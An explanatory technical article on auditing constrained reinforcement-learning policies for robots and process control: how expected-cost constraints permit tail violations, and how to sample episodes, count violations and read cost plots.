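# Auditing a constrained reinforcement-learning policy by counting constraint violations over many episodes

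## What a constrained policy is trained to satisfy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning, often called safe reinforcement learning, adds a cost that measures unsafe behaviour and a limit on that cost. Researchers apply it to robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where maximising reward alone would favour dangerous shortcuts. The most direct way to check whether a trained program keeps to the limit is to stop the learning, run the program many times, and count how often it exceeds the limit. What this count can show depends on what the limit restricts, which is usually only the average cost.

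As an example, a small simulated robot must drive across a flat floor to a marked goal. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere, until time runs out. Parts of the floor are hazard zones. The robot's *policy* is the trained rule that maps its observations to an action, here a push forwards or backwards and a turn. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from a starting state to termination or the time limit, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs in that episode. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching goals. Each step inside a hazard zone adds a cost of 1, and the *episode cost* is the sum of these costs. The *budget*, written d, is the largest episode cost that the constraint allows.

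The standard mathematical model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use, it has these parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a non-negative cost function, a distribution of starting states, a maximum episode length H and the budget d. A policy π acting in this process produces a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ), known as the return, and total cost C(τ). Both totals vary between episodes, since the starting state varies and the dynamics or the policy may be random. The usual objective is

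$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d,$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The condition on the right is the expected-cost constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put its popularity down to convenience: expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the existing theory carries over.

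Tetteh and Fleming give a simple example of how a policy can satisfy a constraint on average cost while some episodes exceed the budget. The budget is 25, and out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, well below the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Those ten episodes could each have a cost of 250 and the mean would still be only 25. A policy can also exceed the budget often by a small amount. If 25 of every 26 episodes have a cost of 26 and the other has a cost of 0, the mean is exactly 25, but 96% of episodes are over budget.

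These numbers are invented, but an optimal policy can produce the same kind of spread. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a simple task in which going left adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the damage. If expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is 5, but one episode in six ends with no damage and about a third end with more than 5, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33. If damage may not exceed 5 in any episode, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies have the same expected reward, so the usual objective does not favor the second.

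### Safety-Gymnasium

Most of the evidence on trained policies comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated tasks built as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. The robot above is Point, the simplest in the suite, doing the Goal task. Other navigation tasks involve pushing a box, pressing buttons or circling, and the robots range from Point to four-legged ones. Costs come from hazard zones, pillars, fragile vases and moving obstacles. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body earns reward by moving fast and incurs a cost of one at every step where its speed exceeds a threshold.

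An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps in the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated, and the customary cost budget is 25. Where each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, this budget allows unsafe behaviour on an average of 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode. The budget is a convention for comparing algorithms and is not based on an estimate of how much harm 25 unsafe steps would do.

### Training with a price on cost

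Many algorithms handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that converts cost into lost reward. Training seeks the policy that maximises, and the multiplier that minimises,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - d).$$

In practice, the learner alternates between improving the policy on the penalised reward r − λc and adjusting λ in proportion to the gap between the measured average cost and d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that spends four steps in a hazard zone is worth taking only if it gains more than two units of reward. The value of λ rises while the average cost is above d and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, can fall again once the cost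 is safely below d.

This procedure doesn't limit the cost of any single episode, because the update to λ depends only on the average. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. Both average 10, which is below the budget of 25, so λ falls by the same amount for each. The second policy is then penalized less for cost, even though it already reaches four times the budget in a tenth of its episodes.

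Even the average cost can swing above and below the budget during training, because the policy and the penalty on cost keep reacting to each other. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, stress that the policies may satisfy the constraint on average over the course of training while the final policy, which is the one people deploy, breaks it. They prove that a stabilised version of the method converges to a good final policy, but only for a restricted class of policies and under assumptions about how accurately the learner can evaluate them. Their experiment is on a synthetic problem. Tetteh and Fleming note that implementations also train their value estimates on discounted costs, in which later steps count for less, whereas the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. With the discount factor of 0.99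 that Ji and colleagues use, a cost 500 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.7%.

Ji and colleagues published results in which PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm with such a multiplier, had a mean cost above the budget of 25 in 15 of 40 navigation tasks and one of six locomotion tasks. Each mean comes from ten evaluation iterations, and two of the 15 exceed the budget by only about one unit, so those two may be noise. Most of the others exceed it by much more. Some policies also met the budget but hardly did the task. In one task, a four-legged robot kept out of the hazards and had a mean cost of zero, but its return was 2, compared with 43 for an unconstrained policy.

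Tetteh and Fleming evaluated final policies for 100 episodes each and found mean costs of 47 to 87 in eight of nine pairings of algorithm and task, including all six Lagrangian pairings. Their results conflict with those of Ji and colleagues in one case. Ji and colleagues reported a mean cost of 23 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, while Tetteh and Fleming reported 47 for it on the same Goal task with the Point robot. Separate training runs of an algorithm can end on opposite sides of the budget, so there is good reason to audit the policy intended for use rather than rely on its algorithm's reputation.

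Better control of λ helps reduce violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares the plain multiplier with two controllers borrowed from engineering. On a task in which a car presses buttons, the violation rate was about 90% with the plain multiplier, 85% with the older controller and 50% with the newer one. These rates were measured during training, while the policy was still changing, so a frozen policy might do better or worse. Other work tries to keep every policy within the limit during training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their method does this with high probability, given enough prior knowledge of the dynamics to name a safe policy at the start. But the limit is still on expected cost.

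### Four meanings of "within the limit"

A developer who calls a policy safe may mean that it meets any of four requirements. In the table, δ is the tolerated share of bad episodes, such as 0.05.

| Requirement | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost within budget | $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$ | Episodes far over budget, if others are cheap |
| Violation probability below a threshold | $\Pr[C(\tau) > d] \le \delta$ | Any cost at all in a share δ of episodes |
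| No violation in any episode | $\Pr[C(\tau) \le d] = 1$ | Up to d of unsafe behaviour every time |
| No unsafe state at any step | $\Pr[s_t \text{ is safe for all } t] = 1$ | No unsafe state, ever |

A *violation* is an episode that breaks the stated limit, and the *violation probability*, p, is the chance that a new episode under the same conditions is a violation. If cost arises only in unsafe states, a policy that never enters one has an episode cost of zero and so never exceeds a budget. A policy that never exceeds the budget has a violation probability of zero and an average episode cost within the budget. The reverse implications do not hold.

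A policy can meet a limit on average cost without meeting a limit on the probability of violation, and vice versa. The policy above, which has a cost of 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes, meets the average limit even though nearly every episode is a violation. A policy with zero cost in 96% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other 4% meets a 5% threshold on violations, but its mean cost of 40 exceeds the average limit.

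A constraint on average cost can also bound the probability of a violation, but the average must be kept far below the budget. Since cost is never negative, Markov's inequality gives Pr[C > d] ≤ 𝔼[C]/d. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 5% with a budget of 25 using this inequality, a developer would have to keep the mean cost at or below 1.25. Wachi and colleagues similarly show that the probability of entering any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. This bound is loose when unsafe steps come in clusters. If a robot spends 100 steps in a hazard zone in one episode out of 100, the expected number of unsafe steps is 1, so the bound is uninformative, while the true probability is 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable choice of cost makes the average constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that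 the two are not equivalent. They do coincide when an episode can incur the cost only once. In a spacecraft-landing example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a crash has a cost of one, so the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of crashing.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability of staying safe for a whole episode with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over the steps, because standard algorithms can optimise that average. A high average is necessary for safety over the whole episode but not sufficient. For example, a robot that is safe on 99.9% of its steps may still have one unsafe step in every 1,000-step episode, in which case it never completes an episode safely.

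The appropriate requirement depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases in which exceeding a limit even once is unacceptable, such as the torque on a robot's joint or the pressure in a chemical plant. Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter requirements usually lower the reward. An auditor counts every over-budget episode as a violation, even if the developer trained the policy only to limit the average across episodes. A policy can therefore satisfy its training objective and still produce many violations.

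### What an audit takes in and what it returns

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, define the check as a function that takes an environment, a requirement and a policy's parameters, and returns true or false. The requirement specifies the probability with which the safety condition must hold and the confidence that the verifier must reach before it returns a result. Their procedure generates an episode, adds up its cost, records a success if the total is zero, and updates the confidence. It repeats these steps until the confidence is high enough to decide whether the policy meets the requirement.

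An audit with a fixed number of episodes needs much the same inputs. The policy must be frozen so that every episode tests the same rule, and the auditor must decide whether it samples its actions or always takes its mean action, as in Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation. The other inputs are the *tested conditions* (the distribution of starting states, disturbances and dynamics from which the episodes come), the limit, the tolerated violation probability and the number of episodes, n.

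The auditor records the cost and return of each of n episodes and counts the violations, k. For a requirement on the average, the auditor reports the mean cost with a margin of error, and may add the tail average (CVaR), which is the mean cost over a stated fraction of episodes with the highest costs. For a requirement on the violation probability, p, the auditor reports k/n and an upper confidence bound, a value that lies above the true p with a stated confidence. One violation or one unsafe state is enough to refute the two absolute requirements, but sampling alone cannot confirm them, however many clean episodes it produces.

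## Choosing and recording the episodes

The share of episodes with a violation, k/n, is a sound estimate of the violation probability only if the n episodes are independent and all come from the tested conditions. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that the outcome of one episode must not influence another, and conditions must not shift between episodes. Most of the sampling procedure is designed to meet these two requirements.

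### Before the first episode

The auditor first stops all learning and saves the policy's parameters. In *Memory or a Clock?*, a study of evaluation noise on a small grid-world task, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) also checks a digital fingerprint of each saved policy before loading it, to avoid testing the wrong file.

Training episodes can't replace test episodes, because they come from a series of earlier policies and the learner has already adjusted the final policy to them. Choosing among saved versions causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer saves ten versions, all with a true violation probability of 10%, tests each on 100 episodes and reports the lowest count. That count will average about 6, although each version's expected count is 10. The developer should therefore choose the version on one set of episodes and audit it on another. Reveron-Fonseca keeps separate maps for training,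 for choosing a version and for testing, and opens a final sealed set only after finalizing the analysis.

The violation rule must be exact, including whether a cost equal to the limit counts as a violation. In the benchmark tables of *On-Policy Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe, two algorithms based on early termination have a mean cost of exactly 25.00 on several tasks, with a standard deviation of zero. These policies never violate the limit if a violation means a cost above 25, but always do if a cost of 25 counts. Tetteh and Fleming accept an episode cost of 25, whereas *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium, requires a policy's cost to stay below 25. The auditor must also decide whether failing the task counts. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an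 episode as a failure if it exceeds the budget or misses its goal, so that a policy cannot pass by ending its episodes early.

The auditor also has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the goal is 20 episodes without a violation, and the policy has a 10% chance of a violation in each episode. A single attempt succeeds 12% of the time. An auditor who restarts after each failure, and reports only the clean set, will succeed within five attempts 48% of the time. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of episodes and the rule for choosing starting conditions before collecting any data, and they warn against continuing until enough results are favourable. An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs a confidence sequence, a bound that remains valid under repeated checking.

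### Drawing, running and storing the episodes

A simulator generates its random layouts, starting positions and disturbances from an integer called a seed. If the auditor uses the same seed 100 times and the policy always takes its mean action, the auditor usually records the same episode 100 times. Tetteh and Fleming give episode *i* the seed 1000 + *i*, so each episode has a new layout that other researchers can regenerate. Every policy then faces the same 100 layouts, which makes comparisons fairer. But a developer who keeps adjusting a policy to do well on those layouts is in effect training on them.

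New seed numbers do not guarantee new scenarios. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports tests in a driving simulator with seeds 10000 to 10049, and notes that the simulator maps these seeds back into the pool of training scenarios. Comparing the layouts is safer. Reveron-Fonseca computes a fingerprint of each map's physical state and removes duplicates.

An auditor learns little about new layouts by repeating episodes on a few. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, a simple network's success rate varied so much between maps that he could not use 64 test maps to estimate its success rate on new maps to within five percentage points, however many policies he trained. An auditor with time for 100 episodes should normally run each on a different layout, drawing the layouts in the proportions specified in the tested conditions.

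Nothing should carry over from one episode to the next. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state each time and draw new noise. If the policy has an internal memory, the auditor must clear that too, or the robot will start with information about hazards in the previous layout. Physical tests are harder to reset because motors warm up and batteries drain. Vincent and colleagues give the example of lighting that changes between episodes as the sun sets. Such carry-over can make violations cluster, and 100 episodes then provide less information than 100 independent ones.

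Each episode should run until it terminates or reaches the time limit, and the auditor should keep every episode that starts. A violent collision may crash the simulator, so discarding crashed episodes or replacing them with episodes from new seeds can discard violations. When interruptions stopped two of Reveron-Fonseca's training runs, he repeated them with the same seeds and kept the partial output.

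The auditor should store the whole trajectory, along with the seed, the starting state and the reason the episode ended. Anyone can then apply a different budget or violation rule without running new episodes. Summaries are less useful. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, could not compute tail averages during training for one group of policies because the logs lacked the costs of individual episodes. A seed cannot replace the trajectory. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* describes one set of tasks in which seeds do not reproduce the starting conditions at all. It also reports repeating five training runs on another task, where the costs in four of the five pairs differed more than twofold at some point.

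### Mean actions and randomised actions

Many trained policies specify a probability distribution over actions. For a robot with continuous controls, this is often a bell curve for each control. The policy can draw a random action from the distribution or always take the mean, or the most likely action if actions are discrete. Researchers often train with random actions, which help the learner explore, and evaluate without them, as Tetteh and Fleming do. Reveron-Fonseca keeps the random actions during evaluation.

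The two can give very different results because a constrained policy may depend on its randomness to stay within the limit. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general form of an optimal policy under one expected-cost constraint. The policy is deterministic except in one state, where it chooses randomly between two actions. When the constraint affects the solution, the probabilities are set so that expected cost exactly equals the limit. In the left-or-right task of the previous section, always taking the optimal policy's most likely action would mean going left forever, and the damage would never stop. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) treats finding a good deterministic policy as a separate problem.

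An audit of the mean action can also miss violations that occur when actions are sampled. If a robot's mean path passes just outside a hazard zone, random variation will sometimes push it in, but the audit will record no violations.

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) puts a bound on the gap for a hybrid truck whose battery must end a trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. Let ξ be the distance by which the final charge misses this band. Then

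$$\xi_{\text{mean action}} \le \mathbb{E}[\xi_{\text{random actions}}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C \sum_t \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t,$$

where Σₜ is the covariance of the random variation in the actions at step t, its trace tr Σₜ is the total variance, and C is a limit on how sharply the relation between actions and final charge curves. If the relation is a straight line, C is zero, and the mean action misses by no more than the random actions do on average. If the relation curves, the average outcome of varied actions differs from the outcome of the average action, so a good result with random actions does not guarantee a good one without them.

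The truck experiment shows how large the gap can be. The researchers trained ten policies with a version of PPO-Lagrangian. Each policy accepts different settings for trading off fuel, emissions and wear. On one highway route, two of the policies met the constraint more than 99.7% of the time during training, with random actions. With mean actions, 26 of 32 settings for one policy and 30 of 32 for the other left the battery 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points below the permitted band. The comparison is not exact, because the training figure covers randomly chosen settings rather than these 32, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

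The auditor should test the policy in the form people will use. If the deployed policy uses random actions, the auditor should sample new ones in every episode. If a developer switches the randomness off after an audit, the policy needs a new audit.

### Violations that the cost signal misses

An audit can count only the violations that the cost signal records. Suppose 4% of episodes contain a violation and the cost signal misses a quarter of those episodes. The audit will then report about 3%, and running more episodes will not correct the error. The problem is worse when the policy and the cost signal rely on the same sensor, because the robot is more likely to hit an obstacle that the sensor misses, and the collision is less likely to be recorded. The auditor can avoid this in simulation by computing cost from the true state, and can reduce it on a physical robot by using a separate sensor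 to detect violations.

The definition of cost leaves out some unsafe events. In the CRAX task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards without incurring one. If the block represented a fragile load, the policy could damage it in every episode and still have a cost of zero.

Costs can also go unrecorded between time steps. The simulated four-legged robot in CRAX has a control step of 0.05 seconds. At 2.62 metres per second, its speed limit at the lowest difficulty, it travels 13 centimetres between cost checks and could clip the corner of a hazard unnoticed. Checking more often, or recording the closest approach between steps, reduces this error. Another CRAX task checks a robotic arm for collisions only at selected points along its length, so a small hazard could fit between them.

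The time limit also matters. If the chance of an unsafe event is 1% in every 1,000 steps, the chance over 10,000 steps is 9.6%. This assumes constant risk, which an audit of short episodes can't check. A robot that slowly drifts off course may be safe for the first 1,000 steps and unsafe afterwards. A policy can also depend on the time limit itself. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, which stopped episodes after 32 steps, giving a network without memory the current step number raised its success rate from 65% to 92%. Such a network has never received a step number above the limit, so its behaviour beyond that point is unknown.

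### One policy or the training method

An audit can assess the reliability of a policy, the method that produced it, or both. Running 100 independent episodes of one policy gives 100 observations of that policy but only one of the method, because another training run might produce a much better or worse policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for some tightly bounded measurements but not for a claim that a method is stable across training runs.

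The *design effect* measures how much information the shared origin removes. Take g training runs with m episodes from each. Let r be the within-run correlation, meaning the share of the variance between episodes that comes from differences between training runs. The variance of the overall average is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for gm independent episodes. The effective number of episodes is

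$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{gm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With five training runs, 100 episodes from each and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 500 episodes therefore carry about as much information about the method as 500/30.7 ≈ 16 independent ones. Adding more episodes per run cannot raise this effective number above g/r, which is 5/0.3 ≈ 16.7 here.

The value of r differs greatly between problems. If the average violation probability is 10%, r = 0.3 means the violation probabilities of individual policies have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Reveron-Fonseca's estimates for the simple network imply an r of only about 0.013 for success on new maps. The table gives the effective number of episodes for both values.

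| Training runs | Episodes from each | Effective number, r = 0.3 | Effective number, r = 0.013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 16 | 219 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 17 | 357 |
| 10 | 50 | 32 | 305 |
| 50 | 10 | 135 | 448 |

When r is high, ten times as many episodes from the same five policies add almost nothing, while spreading 500 episodes over more training runs helps a lot. But training usually costs far more than testing, so a developer may not be able to afford the extra runs.

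Tetteh and Fleming found very large differences between training runs when they trained SAC-Lagrangian, another algorithm that penalizes cost, three times on HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit. The tail average over the worst 10% of episodes had a mean of 597 and a standard deviation of 425 across the three policies. Each step adds at most 1 to the cost and an episode has at most 1,000 steps, so no tail average can exceed 1,000. Two of the policies must therefore have had tail averages of at least about 780, while the third had one of about 10 or less, well within the budget of 25. No matter how many episodes were recorded from that third policy, they would not have shown that the other two were far over budget.

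Their own method, OQ-SAC, met the tail criterion on four of five seeds on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. The fifth policy had a tail average of 28.3, but this is the mean of only ten episodes, so another 100 test episodes might put this policy within the budget or one of the others outside it. Even if all five verdicts are right, the 95% confidence interval for the method's success rate runs from 28% to 99%. Pass-or-fail verdicts also discard information. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed saved versions from 30 training runs with new random actions, the verdict on whether the policy had learned the task changed for eight of them. Reporting each policy's cost and violation count preserves the information that a verdict leaves out.

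Pooling results across training runs hides where the variation comes from. OmniSafe, whose benchmark script trains each algorithm with five seeds, reports a mean cost of 59.56 with a standard deviation of 117.37 for TRPO-Lagrangian on a humanoid running task. These figures could come from one bad policy or from several policies that each fail occasionally. Choosing a different policy could fix the first problem but not the second.

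Researchers have not agreed on how many training runs to use. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 discussed neither repeated training nor its variance. It recommends several training runs but doesn't name a number. The runs need different seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains simulated robots, five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies, so they provided no more information than one run.

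Tomilin and colleagues measured how precision improves with more seeds, using 20 training runs per algorithm on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They chose ten seeds and tested each final policy for 128 episodes, but the half-width was still about 30% of the mean on the hardest tasks. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three policies happened to produce similar results.

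## Plotting the trajectories and reading the plots

An auditor who has stored every trajectory can draw four plots to answer four different questions about the same episodes. One plot shows the *constrained variable*, the physical quantity that the safety rule restricts, such as a robot's speed or its distance from the nearest hazard.

| Plot | Each episode is | The limit is | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
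| Constrained variable over time | a curve | a horizontal line at the physical limit | When do episodes break the limit, for how long and by how much? |
| Cumulative cost over time | a curve that never falls | a horizontal line at the budget | When does cost build up, and when does the budget run out? |
| Histogram of episode costs | one unit of a bar's height | a vertical line at the budget | How widely do costs vary, and how many exceed the budget? |
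| Return against cost | a dot | a vertical line at the budget | Does the policy do its task in the episodes that stay within budget? |

Researchers often publish a training curve, which plots average cost against the number of training steps. Each point averages several episodes, usually from a policy that later training changed, so the curve doesn't show how costs differed between episodes or when in each episode they arose. Shading around the curve doesn't show this either, because it usually marks differences between training runs.

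The final policy can also perform differently from what the curve suggests. In one training run on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot must keep below a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming logged a return of 2,715 after 688,000 training steps. When they tested the final policy with mean actions, its return was −628. The drop could be due to training after that point, the switch to mean actions, or both.

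### The constrained variable over time

For HalfCheetah, the auditor plots the robot's forward speed at every step, with one curve per episode and a horizontal line at the speed threshold. For the robot that drives between goals, the auditor can plot the distance to the edge of the nearest hazard zone. The limit is then zero, and the curve falls below it while the robot is inside a zone.

These curves show how far the robot is from the threshold, which the cost does not. A HalfCheetah step has a cost of 1 whether the robot exceeds the threshold by 1% or by 50%, and a cost of 0 whether it moves at 60% of the threshold or at 99%. Two policies can therefore both have no violations even though one nearly exceeds the threshold in every episode. A small change in the robot's weight or the floor's friction could turn those near misses into violations.

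The curves also distinguish episodes with the same total cost. Suppose three episodes each have a cost of 30 against a budget of 25, so each adds one to the violation count. In the first, the robot spends 30 consecutive steps in a hazard zone, perhaps because it is stuck. In the second, it clips ten zones for three steps each, which suggests that it steers too close to them. In the third, all 30 costly steps fall within the first 50, which suggests a problem with the starting position. A developer would need to fix each problem differently.

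Colouring the curves by starting state can help to explain why costs vary between episodes. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a double pendulum, a task in which safety conflicts with performance. Two standard algorithms kept the average cost within the budget, but their policies favoured performance from some starting states and safety from others, so the costs varied widely even though the pendulum itself behaved deterministically.

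### Cumulative cost over time

Since cost is never negative, an episode's cumulative cost can only rise or stay level. The curve is flat while the policy behaves safely and steep during a run of costly steps. The episode becomes a violation when the curve crosses the budget line, and remains one. Sootla and colleagues also use cumulative cost to control the policy. They give the policy an extra input, the fraction of the budget that remains, and penalise it at every step after the budget has run out. A plot of that input looks like the cumulative-cost curve upside down.

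Tetteh and Fleming plot 40 episodes for each task, all from one policy trained with their OQ-SAC method. They highlight the four episodes with the highest final costs and draw a dashed line at the budget of 25. On the running and walking tasks, the curves stay near zero. On the navigation tasks, the highest-cost episodes accumulate cost over much of their length rather than in a single brief accident. A slow rise gives a supervisor time to stop the robot, which a sudden one may not.

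When an episode ends early, the auditor should extend its curve at the final value, as Tetteh and Fleming do. Otherwise the right-hand side of the plot includes only the episodes that lasted. If robots that enter hazards also tend to fall over and end the episode, the episodes with the most violations would be missing from that part of the plot.

### Histograms and box plots of episode cost

A histogram shows the distribution of total costs clearly but leaves out timing. Tetteh and Fleming recorded 200 episodes from each of two policies trained with SAC-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, the costs formed separate low and high groups, and 85 episodes had total costs above 250, ten times the budget. On PointButton1, in which a robot presses buttons among hazards, the costs were more spread out and only six episodes had totals above 250. Separate groups suggest that the policy behaves in two distinct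 ways, so comparing a few curves from each group would help an auditor. The mean could fall in the gap between the groups and not match any episode.

A histogram can hide violations. If the budget is 25, a bar that covers costs from 20 to 30 mixes safe episodes with violations, so one bar should end exactly at the budget. A single violation is hard to see beside a bar of 199 safe episodes unless the vertical axis is logarithmic or the auditor prints the count.

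Sootla and colleagues use box plots instead. They trained with five seeds, evaluated the policies on 100 trajectories, and divided every cost by the budget so that the limit is always 1. The box covers the middle half of the costs, and a black dot marks the mean. Episodes whose costs lie more than one and a half box heights beyond the box appear as separate points, called outliers. On a pendulum swing-up task, no outlier from their method crossed the limit, while the Lagrangian methods had trajectories over it. On a harder navigation task, a few outliers from their method crossed the limit, while two standard algorithms regularly exceeded it.

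They describe the pendulum policies as safe "with probability 1", but a finite set of points can't establish that. A box plot can also understate the number of violations. If 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100, the box shrinks to a line at zero and the ten violations overlap as a single point. If more than a quarter of the episodes are violations, some of them fall inside the box, where the plot doesn't show them individually.

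### Return against cost

A policy can avoid cost by doing nothing, so the auditor needs to see both the total reward and the total cost of each episode. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) plot previously recorded trajectories with total cost on the horizontal axis, total reward on the vertical axis and a threshold at a cost of 40. For training, they use the trajectories with low cost and high reward as examples to imitate, and the unsafe ones and the safe ones with the lowest rewards as examples to avoid.

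Tetteh and Fleming draw the same kind of plot, with 200 episodes for each trained policy. With OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within budget, and the safe episodes had median returns of 2,931 and 2,962, respectively. On PointGoal2, a crowded version of the goal task, the safe episodes had returns close to zero. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined low cost with high return.

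From these plots, Tetteh and Fleming suggest that safe, high-return episodes must already be common for training to bring a policy's worst episodes within budget without losing return. Their evidence is an association across eight tasks. Every success was on a locomotion task and every failure on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

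A related test shows why the violation count should be read alongside the return. A separate policy was trained for each of several numbers of hazards in PointGoal1, the easier goal task, and run for 100 episodes. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the mean return was −0.4. With one hazard, 90% were within budget, and the mean return was 27.9. The two-hazard policy failed at the task, but it looks better if only violations are counted. With eight hazards, 34% of episodes were within budget, and their mean return was 27.7, close to the overall mean of 26.8. The violations in that case don't seem to have increased the policy's reward.

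Readers should check what each dot represents. A second scatter plot by Gong and colleagues has the same axes but one dot per task. A dot on the safe side means that the task's summary cost was within the threshold, but individual episodes may still have exceeded it.

### Bands around the curves

Hundreds of curves are hard to read, so many papers replace them with a shaded band. At each step, the band covers the range between two percentiles of the values from all episodes, such as the 1st and 99th. This is a *pointwise band*, since the percentiles are computed separately at each step. Its upper edge usually doesn't match any single episode's curve, because different episodes supply the 99th percentile at different steps.

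The band describes each step separately, but it is commonly misread as describing whole episodes. If 99.9% of episodes are within the limit at each of 1,000 steps, the share of episodes that exceed the limit at least once could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the same episodes are outside at every step, and 100% if a different 0.1% of episodes is outside at each step, because 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

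In general, if qₜ is the share of episodes outside the limit at step t, then

$$\max_t q_t \;\le\; \Pr[\text{at least one excursion}] \;\le\; \sum_t q_t.$$

The right-hand part is Boole's inequality. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) applies it to three constraints, dividing a permitted violation probability of 0.1% equally among them. Dividing a 5% tolerance equally among 1,000 steps would allow only 0.005% of episodes to be outside the limit at each step. An auditor can't measure a share that small with 100 episodes, because each episode is 1% of the total.

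Steps in a real episode are not independent, because a robot's speed depends on its speed just before. Knowing how long excursions last narrows the range. In the example above, episodes average one step outside the limit. If every excursion lasts at least ten steps, no more than 10% of episodes can contain an excursion.

Researchers in chemical process control often plot hundreds of simulated trajectories against a limit. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) simulate a bioreactor in which bacteria produce a food colouring. One constraint limits the nitrate concentration and another limits the ratio of product to biomass. They compare a policy trained to keep a safety margin with one trained without it, using 1,000 trajectories and bands from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The bands look similar at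 full scale, so the researchers add enlarged panels to show the difference. Nearly half of the trajectories without the margin broke a limit, while none with it did.

Many trajectories can violate a limit even when the plotted band never crosses it. With two limits and 12 time intervals, each trajectory has 24 chances to break one. If the edge of a 98th-percentile band just touches the limit each time, up to 2% of trajectories can be outside on each occasion, or up to 48% in total. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) shows shaded bands for a learned policy that lie entirely within the limit, and describes this as a sign that the policy satisfies the constraint with high probability. It also reports a violation probability of 9% for that policy. A conventional controller in the same study satisfied one of the constraints on average but had a violation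 rate of 66%.

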